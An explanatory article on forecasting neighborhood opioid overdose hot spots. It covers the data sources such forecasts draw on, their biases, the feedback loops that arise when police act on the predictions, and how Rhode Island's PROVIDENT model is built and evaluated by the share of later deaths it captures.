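# Predicting opioid hot spots from community data, and what happens when the predictions direct policing

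## The overdose crisis and why officials want to predict it

Overdose forecasting uses local records to estimate which neighborhoods will have the most drug overdoses over the coming months or year. Health departments and university researchers in the United States make these forecasts to decide where to send outreach workers and medicine. Police departments have used similar methods to forecast crime since the early 2010s, and they may also be interested in maps of expected overdoses because many overdoses involve illegal drugs.

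### Opioids, overdose and treatment

Opioids are drugs that relieve pain and, in high doses, stop a person's breathing. They include prescription painkillers such as oxycodone, the illegal drug heroin, and fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that anesthetists use in surgery and that illegal laboratories now make in bulk. *Overdose Prevention Data Channel*, a page from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes fentanyl as up to 50 times as strong as heroin and 100 times as strong as morphine. The difference between a usual dose and a deadly one can therefore be a milligram or two, and people who buy fentanyl on the street seldom know how much they have.

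People who use opioids regularly develop tolerance, so they need larger doses for the same effect and can survive doses that would kill a new user. They also become dependent, which means their bodies need the drug to work normally and stopping brings on withdrawal, with nausea, diarrhea, fever and chills. Tolerance can fade in as little as a few days, according to the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, so a person who returns to their old dose after a couple of weeks without opioids may overdose. This is one reason the CDC lists recent release from jail or prison as a time of especially high risk. For the same reason, anything that interrupts someone's supply, including an arrest, can make the next dose more dangerous.

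Clinicians diagnose opioid use disorder, commonly called addiction, when a person shows at least two of eleven signs within a year, such as craving, failed attempts to cut down, and continued use despite harm. No public dataset counts the disorder by neighborhood, so forecasters mostly work with overdoses, but those who overdose and those with the disorder are only partly the same people. In *Overdose Deaths Declining*, an opinion article on federal policy, Andres and Bretan (2026) point out that some people who overdose use drugs only occasionally or took fentanyl without knowing it.

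An opioid overdose kills by slowing and then stopping a person's breathing, which usually leaves someone else a few minutes to help. Naloxone, given as a nasal spray or an injection, restores breathing by pushing opioids off their receptors in the brain. Americans have been able to buy the spray without a prescription since 2023. Anyone planning where to put naloxone has to consider that it does nothing against cocaine or methamphetamine, wears off within an hour or two, and requires another person to be there to give it.

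Longer-term treatment relies on three medications. Methadone and buprenorphine are long-acting opioids that hold off withdrawal and craving without the highs and lows of street drugs. Naltrexone instead blocks the effect of opioids. There are also harm reduction services, which lower the dangers of drug use without requiring people to stop, for example by handing out naloxone and sterile syringes.

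### The rise and fall in deaths

The American overdose crisis began with prescription painkillers in the 1990s, then shifted toward heroin around 2010 and later toward illegally made fentanyl, which has driven the death toll since the mid-2010s. In 1979, drug overdoses of all kinds killed 1.1 people per 100,000, according to *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026). The rate reached about 32 in the early 2020s and had fallen to 19.5 by April 2026. Some of the rise comes from a change in how officials coded causes of death between 1998 and 1999.

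Overdose deaths peaked at 112,418 in the twelve months to August 2023 and fell 40%, to an estimated 66,937, in the twelve months to April 2026. The latest figure is still about 180 deaths a day, and Dasgupta, of the University of North Carolina's Opioid Data Lab, estimates that a quarter of a million people have died since the peak. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Tanz, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2026) gives official calendar-year totals of 105,007 deaths for 2023 and 79,384 for 2024. For 2025 there is only a provisional estimate, from CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026).

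| Period | Overdose deaths, all drugs | Kind of count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months to August 2023 | 112,418 | Running estimate (the peak) | Dasgupta |
| 2023 | 105,007 | Final | Tanz and colleagues |
| 2024 | 79,384 | Final | Tanz and colleagues |
| 2024 | 81,313 | Provisional estimate | CDC |
| 2025 | 69,973 | Provisional estimate | CDC |
| 12 months to March 2026 | 67,798 | Provisional estimate | CDC |
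| 12 months to April 2026 | 66,937 | Running estimate | Dasgupta |

The two figures for 2024 differ because one is provisional and the other is final. According to CDC's *Provisional Drug Overdose Death Counts*, the agency publishes provisional numbers about four months after the deaths and adjusts them upward for cases still under investigation. The provisional numbers also include foreign residents who die in the United States, whom the final count leaves out.

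An estimated 44,564 overdose deaths in 2025 involved opioids, a little under two thirds of the total. Opioid deaths fell by 10,732 from 2024 to 2025, which accounts for almost all of the overall decline of 11,340. Deaths with no opioid on record barely changed.

No one has established why overdose deaths fell. Brookings' *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses* focuses on four possible causes: wider access to naloxone, more buprenorphine prescribing, the spread of xylazine (a veterinary sedative that sellers mix into fentanyl), and counterfeit pills whose strength varies less than it used to. CDC has not determined how much each contributed. Even Andres and Bretan, who defend the Trump administration's campaign against fentanyl suppliers, concede that the decline is hard to credit to any single enforcement measure. Because the cause is unknown, forecasters can't be sure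 the decline will continue, and they have no good way to predict where it will stop first.

The decline in overdose deaths has already stopped in some places. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, compared county deaths in the years ending in March 2025 and March 2026 for the news site Axios. Deaths fell in 842 counties, rose in 430 and stayed level in 352. Jennings could not determine the trend in nearly half of all counties because the CDC withholds any count between one and nine. Rio Arriba County in New Mexico had the highest rate that Jennings could calculate, at 173 deaths per 100,000 residents, roughly nine times the national rate, while Baltimore had a rate of 82.

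New Mexico, Arizona and Colorado each saw deaths rise by 10% or more in 2025, while Rhode Island, New York and North Carolina were among the states where deaths fell by 25% or more. A change in the drug supply may explain part of the western rise. Tanz and colleagues found that the share of western fentanyl deaths with signs of powder at the scene rose by 73.6% between early 2023 and late 2025, while the share with signs of counterfeit pills fell by 72.4%. Powder is generally stronger. Urine tests from western patients in addiction treatment are also consistent with a stronger supply. Fentanyl concentrations fell by 59% up to the third quarter of 2024, then more than tripled over the next two years, ending about 50% above their starting level. The study cannot show that powder caused the extra deaths, and the patients in treatment are not the people who died. Still, the findings suggest that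 a map of deaths from three years ago may be a poor guide for planning this year's services.

### Why overdoses cluster, and why officials want forecasts

Most of the geographic pattern in overdoses is invisible in county figures. An overdose hot spot is a small area, often a few blocks or a single ZIP code, where overdoses are much more frequent than in surrounding areas. In *Fentanyl's Deadly Footprint* (2026), Okunola, Alabi and colleagues reviewed American studies of such areas published since 2010 and repeatedly found clustering. In Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago, Nesoff and colleagues compared 1,433 overdose deaths that involved fentanyl with 1,838 that did not. The fentanyl deaths clustered more tightly, with a high-risk zone covering two Chicago neighborhoods. The odds that a death involved fentanyl also rose by 11% with each one-unit increase on a scale of neighborhood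 deprivation. This result compares one kind of overdose death with another, so it does not measure how many more people die in poor neighborhoods. Kang and colleagues, also in the review, studied Chicago's ZIP codes from 2018 to 2023 and found higher fentanyl death rates where more residents lived in poverty or with a disability. A study of emergency visits in Virginia found lasting hot spots outside big cities too, in several southwestern counties.

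Several things could explain why overdoses cluster. People who use drugs tend to live, buy and use near one another, particularly where rents are low and housing is unstable. Dealers return to the same corners. One strong batch, sold through one local network, can put a dozen people in the emergency room in a weekend. Such a spike is over in days, but poverty and housing change slowly, and the hot spots they contribute to can last for years, as the early ones in Chicago did. Healthcare Brew's *Why overdose deaths are falling in the US* describes Rhode Island's alarm for spikes, which notifies health officials and others when nonfatal overdoses in any region of the state pass a set number. This alarm works only after the overdoses have started. Forecasting is mainly an attempt to reach the longer-lasting hot spots before the next year's deaths.

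Officials want to predict overdoses because they have limited money and staff to respond to them. The federal agency that funds much of this work awarded about $1.5 billion in State Opioid Response grants in 2025, which has to cover prevention, treatment, overdose reversal and recovery across the country. In 2026 it awarded about $11 million for community-based overdose prevention. A county health department may have one van and a handful of outreach workers, who can't be on every street at once. CDC recommends using local data to decide where resources go, and it publishes a dashboard of overdose deaths down to the level of census tracts.

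Many departments send the van to the neighborhoods where the most people died last year. This practice-as-usual baseline uses no model and is a respectable method, but it is unreliable when each neighborhood has few deaths. Consider a hypothetical city with 100 overdose deaths a year and 400 census block groups, which are areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 residents that researchers treat as neighborhoods. The average block group has a quarter of a death a year, so most record none, including some of the dangerous ones. If deaths occur independently of one another, a block group that averages one death a year over the long run still has a 37% chance ($e^{-1}$) of recording none in a given year. A health department that looked only at last year's deaths would then miss it.

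A statistical model can estimate a block group's underlying overdose risk by combining its own past deaths with data on ambulance calls, poverty, housing conditions and events in neighboring block groups. Researchers in Rhode Island built one such model, PROVIDENT, to rank the state's block groups by expected overdose deaths. The extra data help only if they carry a signal about future deaths, which researchers have to test against the simple baseline.

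### Predicting places and predicting persons

A forecast of this kind scores places. Other models use a patient's medical records, insurance claims or prescription history to estimate that patient's chance of an overdose. The two kinds of model can share much of their mathematics, but their errors have different consequences. A doctor may act on a named patient's wrong score, while a wrong score for a place means that a van goes to the wrong street or misses one that needed it.

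Place forecasts name nobody, and researchers can build them largely from data that contain no names, but they still label everyone who lives in a flagged neighborhood, one that the model puts in its highest-risk group. Hardly any of these residents will overdose. Even at Rio Arriba County's rate, a block group of 1,500 people would have two or three overdose deaths a year on average. This hardly matters to an outreach worker handing out naloxone, because offering a free spray to someone who does not need it does almost no harm. But a police officer who treats presence on the street as grounds for suspicion will be wrong about nearly everyone.

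Police forecasting has the same two branches. Place-based predictive policing uses software to forecast where crime will be recorded, so that commanders can send patrols there. Person-based predictive policing ranks individuals by their predicted involvement in crime. Los Angeles used place-based forecasting and Chicago used person-based forecasting, but both cities have since dropped their best-known systems. Many smaller departments have also used predictive policing.

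### Two responses to the same map

A forecast has an effect only if somebody acts on it, and there are two main ways to do so. Health workers can bring services such as naloxone, sterile syringes, fentanyl test strips and rides to clinics that prescribe buprenorphine. Police can bring drug enforcement, meaning stops, arrests and seizures aimed at possession or sale. Either group could use the same ranked list of neighborhoods without any change to the model.

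Residents of streets with open drug markets often ask for enforcement, and cities from Boston to San Francisco have recently assigned more officers to break up these markets. The R Street Institute, which is skeptical of street-level crackdowns, acknowledges that operations against major traffickers or especially violent networks may make people safer. It worries about drug users and small sellers, and almost half of those sellers have a substance use disorder themselves. Fear of arrest leads people to use alone, inject in a hurry, leave their naloxone at home and hesitate before calling an ambulance. Studies in Indianapolis and San Francisco found more overdoses near drug seizures in the days afterward.

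Okunola and colleagues consider forecasting useful only if labeling a neighborhood brings services and does not intensify punishment. That principle is easier to accept than to follow, because the two responses overlap in practice. Officers carry naloxone and are often first to reach an overdose. Some departments run diversion programs that steer people into treatment before any charge. Several of the data systems that health agencies rely on include reports from police as well as ambulance crews. A city that wants to send outreach workers may find police acting on the same information, which raises the question of whether it can provide outreach without policing, or at least keep the policing from undermining the outreach.

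## What community data measure and what they miss

Opioid use disorder appears in medical records only after a clinician diagnoses it. Many people with the disorder have never been diagnosed, and privacy law keeps the records of those who have out of public datasets. Forecasters therefore predict a proxy, something that agencies record and that they expect to be more common where addiction is more common. Proxies can include deaths, ambulance calls and drug arrests.

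A proxy can be an input to a model, such as last year's ambulance calls, or the outcome that the model predicts. A flawed input usually does less damage, because a model gives little weight to inputs that don't help it predict the outcome. A flawed outcome is harder to fix, because the model will reproduce the flaw and its predictions will look accurate when tested against the same records.

| Data | Who creates the record | What has to happen first | Usual delay | Who or what is missing |
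|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death records | Medical examiners and coroners | Someone dies and tests point to drugs | Weeks to months | People who survive |
| Ambulance runs | 911 dispatchers and paramedics | Someone calls 911 | Hours to days | Overdoses that nobody calls in |
| Prescription monitoring | Pharmacies, for a state database | A pharmacy dispenses a controlled drug | Days | People who use street drugs and are not in treatment |
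| Census surveys | Census Bureau | A household answers questions | Up to several years | Drug use itself |
| Prison releases | Corrections departments | Someone leaves custody | Depends on data sharing | People who have not been locked up |
| 311 complaints | Residents and city staff | Someone asks the city to fix a problem | Often a day | Problems that nobody reports |
| Crime reports | Police, usually after a call | A victim or witness contacts police | Days | Crimes that victims keep to themselves |
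| Drug arrests | Police | An officer finds drugs or a sale | Days | Drug use out of police sight |

### Deaths and ambulance calls

Medical examiners and coroners investigate sudden deaths, order toxicology tests and record a cause. Their records are the most carefully checked evidence of an overdose, but they arrive late and vary in detail between offices. Harris, Anthony and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the overdose crisis*, processed the public records of six offices, covering Connecticut and five counties in Illinois, Wisconsin and California. Some offices update daily, while Connecticut publishes once a year. In the most recent months, the share of opioid deaths involving fentanyl appeared to fall sharply, but only because toxicology results were still pending, so a forecaster who relied on those months would see a false improvement. Cook County and Santa Clara County publish coordinates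 for each death, but Sacramento and San Diego give only ZIP codes, which are too coarse for a forecast by block group.

Even an exact address can be the wrong one, because a person may live in one neighborhood, overdose in another and die in a hospital across town. *Examining the spatial risk environment tied to the opioid crisis*, a study of Lowell, Massachusetts, had to add records of where each injury happened because the official place of death was sometimes the hospital. *The geography of risk*, a New Jersey study, had only home addresses and dropped about 20% of deaths because the address was incomplete. The researchers could not tell whether homeless people made up a large part of that 20%. *Fatal Opioid Overdoses by Historical and Contemporary Neighborhood-Level Structural Racism* used medical examiner's records without home addresses, so the researchers could not tell who had traveled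 to buy and use drugs in the neighborhood where they died. Outreach workers carrying naloxone need to know where people overdose, though where people live may matter more when choosing a site for a clinic.

Overdose deaths are also rare at the block-group level. *Evaluating the predictive performance of different data sources to forecast overdose deaths* (Halifax, Allen and colleagues, 2025) reports 1,072 overdose deaths in Rhode Island from 2019 to 2021, or about 179 every six months across 809 block groups.

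Ambulance records are more plentiful and available much sooner. Agencies generally require paramedics to file them within 24 to 72 hours, according to *Suspected heroin-related overdoses incidents in Cincinnati, Ohio* (2019). *Hotspots Alerts* (2024), from the federally funded National Drug Early Warning System (NDEWS), used dispatch data, 75% of which arrived within a day of the event.

Ambulance data miss overdoses when nobody calls 911, as can happen when a friend reverses one with naloxone. Handing out more naloxone could therefore lower a neighborhood's ambulance count even if just as many people overdosed there. People who fear arrest also have a reason not to call.

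Ambulance data can also overcount opioid overdoses. In Columbus, Ohio, researchers counted a run as an opioid overdose if a responder gave naloxone or if the main complaint was on a list that included cocaine-related disorders, altered mental state and cardiac arrest. Read literally, that definition includes some cardiac arrests unrelated to opioids.

Ambulance calls and deaths can also be concentrated in different places. In British Columbia, rural areas had 9.1% of the fatal overdoses but only 5.7% of the nonfatal ones, according to *Spatial-temporal trends in the risk of illicit drug toxicity death*. A health department that planned from nonfatal overdoses alone would underestimate the danger in rural areas.

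### Prescriptions, prisons and census surveys

Prescription drug monitoring programs are state databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense. States set them up when prescription painkillers were driving the crisis. Illegal fentanyl never passes through a pharmacy, so these databases now miss the drug behind most opioid deaths.

Community data do capture treatment with buprenorphine. Halifax and colleagues built models from many combinations of data, in which prescription variables appeared 39 times. Buprenorphine accounted for 22 of those, and in the linear models more buprenorphine always went with more future deaths. This is probably because buprenorphine is prescribed where many people have opioid use disorder and a doctor treats it. A neighborhood with just as many people in need but no prescriber would look safer than it is. Halifax and colleagues warn that relying heavily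 on this source may steer help toward places that already have services.

Prison release records are useful because overdose risk is high in the weeks after release. Rhode Island's file contributed only three variables and still improved the forecasts. But Rhode Island runs its jails and prisons as one system and has no federal prison, so one agency holds all the records. Elsewhere, a forecaster may need agreements with several county sheriffs, a state department and the federal government. The recorded location is the place of release, which may not be where the person ends up staying. Release records also reflect any patterns in the original arrests and sentences.

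The Census Bureau's American Community Survey is free and nationwide. Its questions cover income, housing, schooling and work, but not drug use. The Bureau pools five years of answers to get usable estimates for areas as small as a block group, so a neighborhood that changed last year will barely look different in the data. In Rhode Island, census data plus any one of the ambulance, prescription or release records were enough for a useful forecast.

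Census variables can predict overdose deaths well without showing how to prevent them. Gavali, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the factors related to the opioid epidemic using machine learning*, trained a model to identify the Delaware census tracts with the highest overdose death rates from 2013 to 2019. The second most important of their 55 predictors was the number of households that heat with coal. That number was missing in almost 27% of the records, and they filled the gaps with averages from across the years. They interpreted coal heating as a sign that an area is rural, which is plausible, but coal heating isn't a useful basis for planning a health program.

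### Complaints to the city

Many American cities have a 311 line, where residents report non-emergency problems such as broken streetlights or abandoned cars. The records are public, precise and often updated daily. In *311 service requests as indicators of neighborhood distress and opioid use disorder* (2020), Li, Hyder and colleagues asked whether Columbus could use these records to find overdose hot spots. Their data were 800,511 requests in 21 categories and 10,426 overdose events from the fire department's ambulance records, all from 2008 to 2017.

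Li and colleagues first looked for types of complaint that, in both halves of the decade, clustered near overdoses and were common in poorer neighborhoods. Ten of the 21 types qualified. They then measured how the 2016 overdoses were distributed around each type of complaint, in rings of 0–150, 150–300 and 300–500 meters. For 2017, they used only the complaints and placed simulated overdoses around them in the same proportions. Finally, they compared the block groups where the simulated overdoses formed hot spots with the real hot spots of 2017.

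Each kind of complaint received an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted hot spots that were real with the share of real hot spots that the method found. A perfect score is 1.

| Complaint | Predicted hot spots that were real | Real hot spots found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code violation (overgrown lots, dangerous buildings) | 91% | 93% | 0.92 |
| Public health (pests, food safety) | 84% | 94% | 0.89 |
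| Street lighting | 78% | 88% | 0.83 |
| Abandoned vehicles | 88% | 79% | 0.83 |
| Law enforcement (narcotics, noise, speeding) | 89% | 63% | 0.73 |
| Water, sewers and drains | 51% | 30% | 0.38 |

Li and colleagues found that complaints about tall grass and crumbling buildings located overdoses better than complaints about crime, a category that includes narcotics. That is encouraging for a health department that would rather not depend on police data. But the study is weaker evidence for forecasting, because it used complaints from 2017 to locate overdoses from the same year. It also did not compare its maps with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the hot spots of 2016 would still be there in 2017. That assumption could be hard to beat, since poverty and housing change slowly.

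A 311 record also requires a resident who notices a problem and expects the city to do something about it, so two streets with the same broken lights can produce very different numbers of calls. Cities define their categories differently, so a model from Columbus may not work elsewhere. In Ohio State University's summary, *City's Municipal Service Requests May Help Identify "Hotspots" for Opioid Use*, the lead researcher wrote that the work is not a predictive policing tool and should be used to plan outreach. Nothing in the method prevents other uses, since anyone can download the complaints.

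### Crime reports and drug arrests

Police records are quick and detailed, but what they measure depends on how each record began. Most burglary records exist because someone called the police, while most drug possession records exist because an officer was there. A burglary can therefore enter the data from a street that police never patrol, but heroin in someone's pocket almost never will. *Factors influencing temporal patterns in crime in a large American city* excluded narcotics from its analysis on the grounds that changes in enforcement would affect the numbers too much.

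In a 2022 University of Maryland dissertation, *Tracking the Dynamics of the Opioid Crisis in the United States*, Xia took the opposite approach and made drug crime the outcome. Xia collected 52,567 drug incidents that Chicago police recorded from 2016 to 2019, about 16,000 of them involving heroin or synthetic drugs. Xia labeled block groups "hot zones" if they and the block groups around them had high drug-crime rates, then trained a random forest, a model that takes a vote among several hundred decision trees, to tell hot zones from the rest of the city. The inputs included vacant lots and buildings, wages, education, and whether the block group and its neighbors had been in a hot zone in the previous period.

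Xia trained the model on data from 2016 to 2018 and tested it on the last months of 2019. It classified 98.3% of block groups correctly for heroin and 90.7% for synthetic drugs. These figures overstate the model's performance because hot zones are rare. In the first nine months of 2016, only 39 of about 2,200 block groups were in a synthetic-drug hot zone, so a model that flagged nothing would have been 98% accurate. The model found 81.4% of the block groups that were actually in heroin hot zones and 60% of those in synthetic-drug hot zones, which is a more useful measure.

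A version of the heroin model that used only the earlier hot zones, with no information on poverty or buildings, was also 98.3% accurate. The heroin model therefore mostly predicted that police would keep recording heroin where they had just recorded it. This is partly an artifact of the training, because each five-month window shared four months with the one before. The social data helped more with synthetic drugs, where accuracy without those data was 87.5%.

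The deeper problem is that the outcome depends on police activity. Let $D_i$ be the amount of drug activity in neighborhood $i$ and $p_i$ the chance that police record any one instance of it. The expected number of records is

$$R_i = p_i D_i.$$

Suppose two neighborhoods each have 1,000 drug sales a year, and police record 10 of them in the first and 30 in the second. A model trained on these records will rate the second neighborhood three times as active, and if patrols stay the same, next year's records will appear to confirm it. If police respond to the forecast by adding patrols there, the gap in recorded sales can widen. No amount of additional crime data can separate the number of sales from the share that police record, so researchers need a data source that does not depend on where police go.

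Xia had no information on policing practices but did compare drug crimes in Chicago with the medical examiner's records of opioid deaths. After adjusting for population, the correlation between drug-crime rates and opioid deaths was 0.61. This is substantial, but it means that crime rates account for only about 37% of the variation in deaths ($0.61^2$). Xia also did not check how many later deaths fell inside the predicted hot zones, which a health department would need to know.

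Police and medical examiner data disagreed strongly about which drugs were involved. In 2019, Chicago police recorded 4,065 heroin incidents and 521 involving synthetic drugs, a category that Xia assumed included fentanyl. The medical examiner found fentanyl in 685 of the city's 879 opioid deaths that year and heroin in 473. Officers probably recorded a lot of powder containing fentanyl as heroin. Whatever the reason, a planner relying on the police data would have underestimated the fentanyl problem.

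Hibdon and Groff (2014), in *What You Find Depends on Where You Look*, compared Seattle's police and ambulance records at a much finer scale, the street segment between two intersections. Both sources placed drug activity on a small number of segments in 2004, but not in the same pattern. Hibdon, Telep and Groff (2017), in *The concentration and stability of drug activity in Seattle, Washington*, repeated the comparison for 2009 to 2014 and found that the patterns differed significantly in every year. These results are compatible with Chicago's, since police and ambulance crews may be busy in the same broad parts of a city and still go to different blocks. That difference matters when choosing where to park a van. Hibdon and Groff recommended that police add ambulance data to their own maps to locate drug hot spots more accurately. Health workers could equally have used the same data to find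 streets the police map left out.

Drug arrests may also reflect where people buy drugs rather than where they live. During the fieldwork for *Structural vulnerability to narcotics-driven firearm violence*, a study of a Puerto Rican neighborhood in Philadelphia, the vast majority of the city's heroin customers were white, and many came into the neighborhood to buy. A map of drug arrests there would have marked the residents' streets as the problem, while many of the people who needed treatment presumably went home to other parts of the city. Naloxone might be useful near the market if buyers use their drugs there, but a clinic might do more good elsewhere.

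Police records of overdoses may reflect where officers spend their time. *Characteristics of events in which police responded to overdoses*, a study of 211 police reports in Rhode Island, found that 67% of the incidents were in predominantly Latinx or Black neighborhoods. The researchers thought heavier police surveillance might be the reason, though overdose deaths had also risen steeply among Black and Latinx people.

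Crime data are easier to defend as an input to a forecast than as the outcome it predicts. *CASTNet* (Ertugrul, Lin and Taskaya-Temizel, 2019) uses a neural network to forecast each neighborhood's overdoses for the next week from the previous ten weeks of crime, counted by type, along with past overdoses and nine census measures. The network also groups neighborhoods with similar patterns and learns how much each group's recent crime helps forecast overdoses in a given neighborhood.

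Ertugrul and colleagues tested CASTNet in two cities. Their Chicago data covered 573,207 crimes and 1,468 opioid deaths, and they kept the 47 neighborhoods with about 80% of the deaths. Their Cincinnati data covered 75,779 crimes and 5,401 ambulance responses to heroin overdoses across 50 neighborhoods.

| Average error (overdoses per neighborhood per week) | Chicago deaths | Cincinnati ambulance responses |
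|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 0.233 | 0.573 |
| Best competing model | 0.168 | 0.482 |
| CASTNet | 0.139 | 0.452 |

CASTNet's error was 17% lower than the best competitor's in Chicago and 6% lower in Cincinnati. But a small average error doesn't show that a model can pick out the right neighborhoods when deaths are as rare as they were in Chicago. The city had 1,468 deaths over 160 weeks, or at most 0.2 a week in the average neighborhood, so predicting zero everywhere would have been off by no more than 0.2 on average. That is a smaller error than the table gives for the historical average.

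It is also unclear how much the crime data contributed. Ertugrul and colleagues removed parts of the network one at a time to see what each added, but never removed the crime counts while keeping the past overdoses. In Chicago, the best predictors of deaths in the same neighborhood were narcotics crimes and assaults. In Cincinnati, where ambulance responses gave the network many more overdoses to learn from, the best local predictor was earlier overdoses. A health department that already receives good ambulance data may gain little by adding police records.

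## How neighborhood overdose forecasts are built and tested

After gathering its data, a health department has to turn several hundred variables into a short list of places. PROVIDENT (Preventing Overdose using Information and Data from the Environment), the Rhode Island model, is a good example because its developers set an accuracy target in advance and published a comparison of its performance with a simple baseline. Researchers at Brown University, New York University and the University of California, Berkeley built the model with the state health department, which then used its forecasts in a randomized trial of outreach.

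### From records to a ranked list

PROVIDENT forecasts the number of accidental overdose deaths over the next six months in each of 809 Rhode Island block groups. The developers left out the state's other six block groups, which cover places such as airports and open water. They and the health department chose six months as a realistic time for outreach organizations to move services from one neighborhood to another.

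From January 2016 to June 2020, the median block group had one overdose death in total, at least a quarter had none, and the highest count was 21.

The inputs are past overdose deaths, ambulance runs for nonfatal opioid overdoses, prescriptions for painkillers and buprenorphine, census survey data, and public records of land use, clinics and social services. None of these data come from the police, and the developers chose sources that most health departments can obtain.

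The model learns from past examples, each of which pairs the number of deaths in one block group during one half-year with these records from the preceding months. To forecast the first half of 2019, for example, it can use records from both halves of 2018. The study period contains nine half-years. The first two could serve only as inputs, which left seven to predict. The developers trained the model on the first five of those and kept the last two for testing.

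They combined two learning methods. The first, gradient boosting, uses decision trees. A decision tree sorts block groups with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether ambulances attended more than three overdoses there, and gives every block group that ends up in the same place the same forecast. One small tree is a crude tool. Boosting starts from a rough guess, measures how wrong it was for each block group, and fits a small tree to the errors. It adds a fraction of that tree's correction to the forecast and repeats the process many times:

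$$F_m(x) = F_{m-1}(x) + \nu\, h_m(x)$$

Here $x$ stands for a block group's inputs, $F_{m-1}$ is the forecast so far, $h_m$ is the new tree, and $\nu$ is a small number, such as 0.1, that limits how much each tree changes the forecast. Suppose the forecast for a block group is 0.2 deaths and one person died, so the error is 0.8. If the new tree puts this block group among others whose errors average 0.5, the forecast rises by 0.05, to 0.25. A random forest instead grows its trees independently.

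The second method, super learner, combines the predictions of several kinds of model. The developers used three: a random forest, boosted trees, and an elastic net, which is a linear regression that shrinks the coefficients of unhelpful variables, often to zero. Super learner splits the data into five parts, trains each model on four of them, uses it to predict the fifth, and repeats this until every part has been predicted. It then weights the models to minimize the squared error of their combined predictions on the held-out data. With enough data, the result should be about as good as the best of the three models.

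PROVIDENT's final forecast for block group $i$ is a weighted average of the two methods:

$$\hat{y}_i = 0.92\,\hat{y}_i^{\,\text{boosting}} + 0.08\,\hat{y}_i^{\,\text{super learner}}$$

The developers chose these weights by trying every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02 and keeping the pair that captured the most deaths. The resulting model is close to pure gradient boosting, perhaps partly because the boosting model used inputs from the two preceding half-years, while super learner used only the latest.

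In the last step, the model ranks the block groups by predicted risk and flags the top 20%, the most that the health department thought outreach organizations could reasonably cover. It also has to flag at least one block group in each of the state's 39 cities and towns, because the trial compared municipalities and the health department did not want a few cities to receive all the resources. As a result, the riskiest block group in a lower-risk town can take the place of a more dangerous one in Providence.

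### Measuring accuracy by the deaths inside the flags

A small average error does not show that a model picks the right neighborhoods, so PROVIDENT's developers measured the share of later deaths that fell inside the flags. If $y_i$ is the number of deaths in block group $i$ over the following six months, $F$ is the set of flagged block groups and $N$ is the total number of block groups, the capture rate is

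$$C = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i}.$$

Flagging 20% of block groups at random would capture about 20% of deaths. The developers and the health department required the model to capture 40% with the same share of block groups before they would use it. That target was demanding, since capture rates in *Translating predictive analytics for public health practice* (Allen, Neill and colleagues, 2023), a case study of earlier Rhode Island models, ranged from 7.5% to 36.4% when services could reach 5% to 20% of neighborhoods.

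The practice-as-usual baseline flags the 20% of block groups with the most deaths over the training years, under the same rule of one per municipality. The developers compared the model and the baseline with the deaths that followed, first in the two test periods and later in two validation periods. Data on deaths in the validation periods became available only after the trial had launched.

| Half-year | PROVIDENT | Boosting alone | Super learner alone | Baseline |
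|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2019 (test) | 37.0% | 35.6% | 33.2% | 34.9% |
| January–June 2020 (test) | 43.3% | 43.3% | 34.9% | 32.1% |
| *Test average* | 40.2% | 39.5% | 34.1% | 33.5% |
| July–December 2020 (validation) | 42.4% | 42.4% | 33.2% | 36.4% |
| January–June 2021 (validation) | 45.7% | 46.2% | 33.0% | 36.0% |
| *Validation average* | 44.1% | 44.3% | 33.1% | 36.2% |

The validation results are better evidence than the test results. The developers chose the combined model over boosting alone because it captured more than 40% of deaths in the test periods and boosting, at 39.5%, did not. A model chosen for its test score will tend to look slightly better on that test than it is. In validation, combining the two methods no longer gave an advantage, and super learner alone did worse than the baseline of past deaths. PROVIDENT still outperformed that baseline, capturing 44.1%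 of deaths against 36.2%.

With about 180 deaths in a half-year, chance can easily move a capture rate by four percentage points in either direction, so the two-point lead in late 2019 is weak evidence on its own. However, PROVIDENT's capture rate was 2 to 11 points higher than the baseline's in all four periods, which would be unlikely if the two methods were equally good.

Forecasts must be tested on later deaths, but some studies that speak of prediction do not do this. In *Social Determinants of Health and Fentanyl Overdose Mortality Across US Counties*, Tiruwa, Ghimire and Shah (2026) trained a boosted-tree model on 2022 deaths in 975 counties and tested it by hiding a fifth of the counties at a time. The model placed 71% of the counties with above-average mortality in the upper half of its ranking. Because the hidden counties' deaths were also from 2022, this result shows that the model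 can estimate mortality in counties missing from that year's data, but the test did not measure whether it can forecast deaths in 2023. Tiruwa and colleagues also list 143 "silent risk" counties, which have heavy social disadvantage but below-median mortality, and recommend watching them closely. Data on later deaths are needed to determine whether the list is an early warning or whether these counties are doing better than expected for reasons the model does not include.

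### What a 44% capture rate means on the ground

The capture rate is easier to judge in numbers of people. PROVIDENT flagged 162 block groups in each update during the trial, according to figures in Skinner, Neill and colleagues, *Assessing User Engagement With an Interactive Mapping Dashboard for Overdose Prevention*. With the state's average of 179 deaths per half-year, the validation capture rates work out like this:

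| | PROVIDENT | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the 162 flagged block groups | 79 | 65 |
| Deaths in the other 647 block groups | 100 | 114 |
| Deaths per flagged block group | 0.49 | 0.40 |

The neighborhoods flagged by the model have about 14 more overdose deaths every six months than those flagged by the baseline. Outreach workers would have been sent to the flagged neighborhoods, but only the trial could show whether their services prevent deaths.

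There is about one death for every two flagged block groups, so at least half of them will have no death in the period. If every flagged block group had the same risk, about 100 of the 162 would have none. Around 90 unflagged block groups would have at least one. Six months without a death in a flagged neighborhood therefore does not show that the forecast was wrong.

Better software can't remove this uncertainty, because deaths this rare are largely a matter of chance even when the underlying risk is known. If every flagged block group had an expected 0.49 deaths and every other block group 0.15, a forecaster who knew these risks exactly would flag the same 162 and still capture only 44% of deaths on average. Risk varies more than this across real neighborhoods, so a better model could probably do better, but nobody knows by how much.

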